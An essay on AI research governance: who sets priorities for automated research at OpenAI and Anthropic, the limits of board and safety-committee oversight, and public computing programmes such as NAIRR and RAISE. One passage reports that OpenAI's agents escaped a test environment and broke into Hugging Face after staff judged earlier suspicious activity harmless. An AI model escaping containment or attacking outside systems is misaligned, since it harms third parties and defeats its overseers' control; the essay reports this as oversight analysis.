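In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" and that "people still set our research priorities". The best public evidence about who those people are comes from Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the company and the OpenAI Foundation. Testifying in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, he said that the company does the AI research and ensures safety, and that the Foundation is "not a research organization" but a "grantmaking organization", as Not For Private Gain reports. The company's own managers and researchers, who answer to Altman and the company's board, therefore set the priorities. OpenAI's staff also chose the problems for its mathematics model.

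These people can direct a great deal of work with a single decision. Suppose a manager tells 1,000 AI agents to spend a month making the next model cheaper to run. Even if the agents choose every experiment, a person has set the priority. But nobody outside the company would have asked whether the agents should have spent the month making the model easier to monitor, or looking for antibiotics.

Under the Preparedness Framework it uses to manage dangerous capabilities, OpenAI is supposed to stop further development if a model reaches a critical level of ability in AI research. Not For Private Gain notes that the narrower framework OpenAI published in May 2026, to comply with laws in California and Europe, omits this commitment. In any case, the rule limits how capable an automated researcher may become and leaves managers free to choose what it works on.

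The Foundation's safety committee might still claim some authority here, because the California agreement gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Its newest member, Christiano, thinks that automating AI research is dangerous in itself. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch, relays his warning that using AI models to train their successors could make capabilities grow beyond their creators' control. Christiano could argue that launching a project to automate AI research is a safety decision that needs the committee's approval. But OpenAI hasn't published its interpretation of "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell whether he would win.

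A win would let the committee veto one kind of research. The committee could then slow the automation of AI research, but it would have no way to make OpenAI study a disease such as silicosis.

The same goal is central to Anthropic's business. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the company's core plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The founders have thus committed the company to one of the most consequential research goals in the field. The trustees can advise against it or elect directors who oppose it, but none of the powers Anthropic has described requires the company to get their approval first.

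### Evaluators, auditors and a lawsuit

Both companies promised more outside scrutiny in the autumn of 2026. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on pace, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that Anthropic will bring in evaluators on its own but won't do the rest unless the whole industry takes part.

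The essay is about how quickly and safely companies build stronger models. An evaluator inside the company might well learn what its AI agents are working on, which is more than outsiders know now. But if the evaluator judged the work safe, they would have no reason to object that it served the wrong people.

On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An auditor usually checks whether a company has followed its own controls, and will have nothing to check on research goals if those controls include no procedure for choosing them. A company that never hired the auditor it promised would not be breaking the law.

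Only the board committees clearly exist. OpenAI formed its committee more than two years before the accord. The members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House. Both committees deal with safety, as their names suggest.

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had endangered the public by testing models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls. Bonta's office also complained that the company hadn't answered its detailed questions about such incidents. The 2025 agreement entitles Bonta to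 regular meetings and "timely information", but the dispute suggests that a right to information can be hard to use, even for a state's chief lawyer.

### The case for leaving control with the companies

OpenAI says it gave the two boards the same directors "to avoid fragmented governance" and to make sure the mission and commercial success advance together. This makes some sense, since separate boards might quarrel over every large project, and directors who never attend the company's meetings may understand too little to object usefully. OpenAI also calls its structure "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry".

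Anthropic argues instead that its founders' votes protect the company from investors who care only about returns. In its filing, it describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns investors that it might delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. A founder who wanted to spend a year on neglected diseases would have more freedom at Anthropic than at an ordinary listed company.

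These are arguments for keeping investors from taking control. They are weaker against outside review of research goals, because a reviewer could ask questions and publish the answers without a board seat or a share of the votes. Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that the safer future is one in which "power is broadly distributed". They were defending wide access to AI, but the same reasoning applies to deciding what AI should discover.

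### Do the boards give way?

In *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Google, whose parent company is an ordinary for-profit corporation. She finds that the three have different structures but similar missions, and that all of them settle conflicts in favour of financial interest. She attributes this largely to the cost of AI, which forces companies to keep raising money.

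The figures in Anthropic's filing show how the pressure could work. According to Mowshowitz, the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so it hardly needs to please investors this year. But it has also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing, and research on an off-patent drug will not help it earn or raise the money it still needs for that.

Other critics doubt that OpenAI's directors would resist management. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes them as largely deferring to Altman. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in 2023, but it reinstated him within days, so the episode probably supports the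 critics. Two directors who joined in 2026 run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI, according to Not For Private Gain, though that alone doesn't show that either has favoured OpenAI.

Kolter's testimony in the Musk case is the best evidence on the other side. He said his committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model and had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back. Weissman's claim was therefore too strong, at least by 2026, and so is Lévesque's if she means every conflict. The committee has also become more independent. When OpenAI set it up, Altman was one of the directors who led it, and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024).

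But the committee can act only on what it knows. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by the agents to a security test on 27 June and advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary. Two weeks later the agents attacked Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee beforehand, and found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company. Part-time directors without staff would find it even harder to review thousands of research decisions, most of which never trigger an alert.

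Anthropic's trust has a shorter record. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks it can hold the company to account only to a limited extent. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when serving the public benefit is expensive.

Under OpenAI's agreement with California, the company must provide its models, research or staff to the Foundation free of charge if the Foundation reasonably needs them to support its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could test this right with a small request, such as a month of model time and a few researchers to look for an old drug that slows silicosis. Nine of the board's 11 members also sit on the company's board, but they would at least have to turn down a specific request. Neither side has published the contract that spells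 out this right, and little is known about what the company has provided under it.

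## Public computing as a counterweight

The OpenAI Foundation may be able to ask OpenAI for a month of model time to look for a silicosis drug, but a lung clinic can't. The clinic needs either a company's permission or computing that no company controls, which public computing is meant to provide. Supporters of public computing want many independent groups to be able to work on what they choose, so they don't need to agree on a single body that can legitimately set research goals.

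Suppose ten funders each have an 80% chance of turning down a worthwhile question. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten turn it down is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If they all follow the same ranking model, they will reject the same questions, and the chance is 80%. This is close to Polanyi's argument from dispersed knowledge, but it doesn't require scientists to be in charge. The ten could include a patients' group and a ministry, as long as each funder decides separately and has the means to act.

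### The American network

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) connects American researchers and teachers with computing, data, AI models and training that other organisations supply. The National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in January 2024 under an executive order from President Biden, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan senators renew their push to codify NAIRR*. GovExec (2026) reports that the pilot's partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, and that it was due to expire in January 2026.

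On 1 September 2026 the foundation announced a longer-term arrangement, a five-year, $35 million award to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a NAIRR operations centre with a partner in Texas. The money pays for management and coordination, but not for research or new machines, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

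NSF says the pilot supported more than 800 research projects and had over 25 private partners. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states. Neither announcement gives the total computing capacity.

Access depends partly on who owns each machine. Georgia Tech's new $20 million supercomputer, Nexus, will support NAIRR and reserves at least 90% of its capacity for researchers who apply through peer review, according to CBS News' *Georgia Tech's new AI supercomputer could help advance medicine*.

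Congress has not yet passed a law establishing NAIRR. Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026) reports that two Republican and two Democratic senators reintroduced a bill to do so on 29 April 2026. BillTrack50 lists no action after the Senate referred the bill to a committee that day. Until Congress passes such a law, NAIRR depends on the priorities and budget of an agency that the White House has proposed to cut by more than half.

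### The European one

The European Union's Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) also brings together existing resources. The European Commission described it in a policy paper, *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025), and launched a pilot that November. Like NAIRR, RAISE has no founding law. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, funds the pilot, and the Commission has left RAISE's further development to the EU budget for 2028–2034.

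CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research* reports that the pilot has €107 million and that Horizon Europe is contributing another €600 million for time at "AI gigafactories", which are very large computing centres. The Greek technology site InfoCom reports that €75 million of the pilot's money is for research networks and doctoral training, and that the Commission will work with the EU's supercomputing body to secure priority for projects that already have EU funding.

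Researchers mostly enter RAISE through grant competitions, so the Commission decides much of what they study when it writes the calls. In one call, *Thematic Networks of Excellence for AI in Science*, the Commission sets materials science as the theme and lets the winning laboratories write a research agenda within it. The Genesis Mission's open call similarly lets applicants choose their question within a set subject.

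In June 2026, RAISE was still a pilot, and the Commission was recruiting leading scientists for a board to help steer it, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026). The Commission sought scientists who study AI or use it in their research, which leaves out most of the people the research affects.

### A dollar for every 800

Processor-hours would be the best unit for comparing these programmes with a frontier company, but money, though rougher, is enough to show the difference in scale. Anthropic has committed to spending about $800 billion on computing, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its stock market filing. The table assumes a euro is worth $1.20.

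| Public commitment | In dollars | Share of $800 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nexus supercomputer | $20 million | 0.003% |
| NAIRR operations centre | $35 million | 0.004% |
| NSF's planned regional AI hubs | $100 million | 0.013% |
| RAISE pilot (€107 million) | $128 million | 0.016% |
| Gigafactory time (€600 million) | $720 million | 0.090% |
| Total | about $1 billion | 0.125% |

The public programmes therefore have about one dollar for every 800 that Anthropic has committed. The commitments cover different periods. The public total leaves out older government supercomputers and donated computing, which could add a lot, but much of the money it includes pays for staff and training. Anthropic will use much of its computing to serve customers, but if it spent only 1% of its commitment on scientific discovery, that would be $8 billion, or eight times the public total.

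Public computing can still be useful. If a public programme had a comparable model, it could give thousands of researchers the few hours of computing that most of OpenAI's October proofs took, though it would struggle to match what the company spent on the Millennium problems.

### A reserve and a levy

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, propose public computing on a larger scale. All seven authors work at Google DeepMind, though they present the paper as their personal views. They expect AI to make hypotheses very easy to produce, leaving computing, laboratories and trial patients as the scarce resources. Like King, they worry that the pursuit of profit would then leave basic theory and the diseases of poor people neglected.

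Their first remedy is a heavily subsidised public reserve of government computing clusters used only for foundational research. Software would allocate the computing at the speed AI agents work, and people would step in depending on the size of a request and the software's confidence in its evaluation.

The second is a levy. Whenever someone trades a commercial discovery and it passes validation, a contract written in software would send a tiny percentage of the licensing fee to a fund for basic science, which would pay for both computing and experiments. Tomašev and colleagues argue that this would help when state budgets are volatile. They don't set a rate, but at 0.1%, $10 billion in licensing fees would raise $10 million, half the cost of Nexus. Raising $1 billion a year at that rate would take $1 trillion in annual fees.

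A company could also avoid the levy by using a discovery only in its own products instead of licensing it. Firms that own both the models and the laboratories would find this easiest, and they are the ones the reserve is supposed to counterbalance. A tax on large purchases of computing would be harder to avoid, though it would also charge companies whose research already serves the public.

Tomašev and colleagues separately propose that public clusters receive part of the royalties from discoveries made with public computing or data. The contracts could also require affordable prices. Otherwise, they warn, the public may pay for the machines while private owners keep most of the return.

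Two further proposals concern neglected diseases. In one, patients pool their records in a secure system, commission an AI agent to analyse them and share ownership of what it finds. Stone-cutters with silicosis, for example, could choose a research question themselves instead of waiting for a ministry to add it to a list. In the other, whoever develops a treatment for a neglected disease earns a voucher for priority on the public clusters. The voucher would be tradeable, so a rich company could buy it and get priority on machines that governments built for researchers who couldn't afford their own.

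### Models that answer to the public

A researcher who runs a company's model on a public computer still depends on the company. If a model were publicly governed, a public body would decide its training goals, its terms of access and when to retire it.

Europe has taken small steps in this direction. The European Commission planned a €30 million funding call for large scientific models in areas such as materials science and climate change, according to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*. In October 2026, the French company Mistral and CERN, the European physics laboratory, announced plans for what they describe as the largest such model in physics, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*. Public control of that model will depend on whether CERN can decide who uses it and retrain it without Mistral.

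Tomašev and colleagues imagine a marketplace for scientific ideas and suggest that bodies such as CERN or the US National Institutes of Health could run it. A consortium of research institutions, grant agencies and regulators could also do so. Either arrangement could govern an AI model too. A consortium would be harder for one government to redirect, but probably slower to agree.

The best argument for a public model is that it gives researchers an alternative to commercial ones. Heidari and Mohseni want the scientific community to keep its skills without becoming wholly dependent on a particular AI system. A public model somewhat weaker than the best commercial one could serve that purpose if it were good enough for real research. But if every university used the same public model, its blind spots would affect all of them, and the ten funders would again reject the same question.

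### Who gets in

Evidence on who receives access is limited. NAIRR's 900 teams and educators average 18 per state, but a programme could reach all 50 states and still give most of its computing to a few famous universities. A useful count would show processor-hours by institution and field, with the same figures for rejected applicants.

NSF describes access to AI infrastructure across the country as "highly uneven". It plans to fund up to ten regional hubs, meant to serve smaller universities and community colleges as well as large ones. CC Daily's *NSF launches $100M AI hub program* (2026) reports that each hub will get $4 million to $12 million over five years, mainly for coordination and training, while the regional partners have to secure the computing. Securing it will be much easier in a state with a wealthy university and a local technology company than in a state with neither.

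*Apply AI*, a European call for basic AI research, is meant to fund a consortium of leading institutions with many research teams. The total budget and the largest possible award are both €17 million, according to DevelopmentAid's listing, so one consortium could take all the money. That may be a good way to build a strong research centre, but it won't add many independent groups setting research priorities.

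### Committees, donors and ministers

If one committee allocates most of the public computing, it becomes the single decision-maker that the programme was supposed to make unnecessary. If its reviewers share the same tastes, they could turn down the silicosis trial every year in good faith. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that narrow interests can capture human judgement, and ask people to make their decisions openly so that others can contest them.

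According to PolicyRisk, a legislation-tracking site, the Senate bill would require an annual public report on NAIRR but exempt a NAIRR committee from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires federal advisory committees to meet in public and have balanced membership. The report would help prevent capture, but the exemption might make capture easier. A stronger protection would be to divide the computing among several committees with different members and criteria, and reserve perhaps a tenth for a lottery among all workable proposals.

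Donors can influence research without sitting on any committee. At a summit in Dublin in October 2026, Google offered up to 200 European researchers access to its scientific models and $3 million in cloud credits, an average of $15,000 each for 200 recipients, according to BOL News' *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud offer $3 million in AI resources*. The Commission will pick the recipients from researchers whom RAISE already funds, as trend's *Google KI für europäische Forscher verfügbar* explains, so Google can't steer the resources to researchers it prefers.

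Google chose the tools, however. They cover proteins, genomes, weather, satellite data and algorithm design, so researchers whose questions fit those areas have a head start. A laboratory that builds its methods around these tools may also have to pay Google or start again once the credits run out. The Commission asks donors for sustained support beyond their direct commercial interests and will review the pledges every year. It could also ask each donor to give a year's notice before withdrawing and to let researchers take their data and methods elsewhere.

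Governments attach their own priorities too. Ashley Atkins, deputy director of the NAIRR operations centre, said it was specifically aligned with the Genesis Mission, according to Bruch. NSF presents its hubs as a response to recommendations from Kratsios, who also helped decide the Genesis list. This could simply mean that more scientists get to use AI. Comparing approval rates for proposals on climate, which the Genesis list left out, with those for similar proposals on listed subjects would help show whether it also narrows what they can study.

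Free computing also doesn't pay for clinical trials, so a silicosis clinic could find a promising old drug and still be unable to test it.

### One large system or a hundred small ones

The main argument against distributing computing is that large systems may achieve much more with it. Tomašev and colleagues note that the Navier–Stokes result took a large deployment of the most advanced models, so even mathematics can be capital-intensive. They also warn that separate national programmes would repeat one another's successes and expensive failures.

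A simple model shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose that a group with computing c produces k·cᵃ distinct, worthwhile results. If a is 1, doubling the computing doubles the results. If a is more than 1, large systems get more from each processor, and if it is less than 1, small ones do. Now divide a total of C among n equal groups, and let d be the share of their results that duplicate others:

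- One system produces k·Cᵃ
- The n groups produce (1 − d)·n·k·(C/n)ᵃ
- Dividing the second by the first gives (1 − d)·n¹⁻ᵃ

With 100 groups and 30% duplication, dividing the computing gives 1.76 times as many results as leaving it all with one group if a is 0.8, but only 0.44 times as many if a is 1.1. The two arrangements produce the same number of results when a is about 0.92.

Publishing failed experiments could let the 100 groups outproduce the single system without merging. If a is 0.95 and duplication is 30%, the groups produce 0.88 times as much as the single system. If they publish their failures, as Tomašev and colleagues recommend, and duplication falls to 10%, they produce 1.13 times as much. Some repetition is still worth keeping, since an experiment may have failed because of a contaminated sample.

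Comparing allocation sizes therefore requires counting the distinct, worthwhile results that each size produces. NAIRR could do this by taking approved proposals of similar quality and randomly giving 10 of them 100 units of computing each and another 100 of them 10 units each, so that each group gets 1,000 units in total. After three years, a panel that didn't know the allocations would judge the results and remove duplicates. If the large projects produced 30 good results and the small ones 45, smaller allocations would have been better at that scale.

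The trial's results might not hold at a frontier company, where projects could be thousands of times larger. Companies could provide the missing evidence by publishing their failures and the cost of each attempt, which is close to what AGMAI asked OpenAI to do. The panel should also record which questions the groups studied, because one system could have the best total and still produce nothing on silicosis.

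The best way to allocate public computing may also differ between training a model and using it. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing in one place, while thousands of people can ask the finished model unrelated questions. If the measurements confirm this difference, governments could pool their money to train a few public models and divide the time on them among many groups, much as physicists share the collider at CERN.
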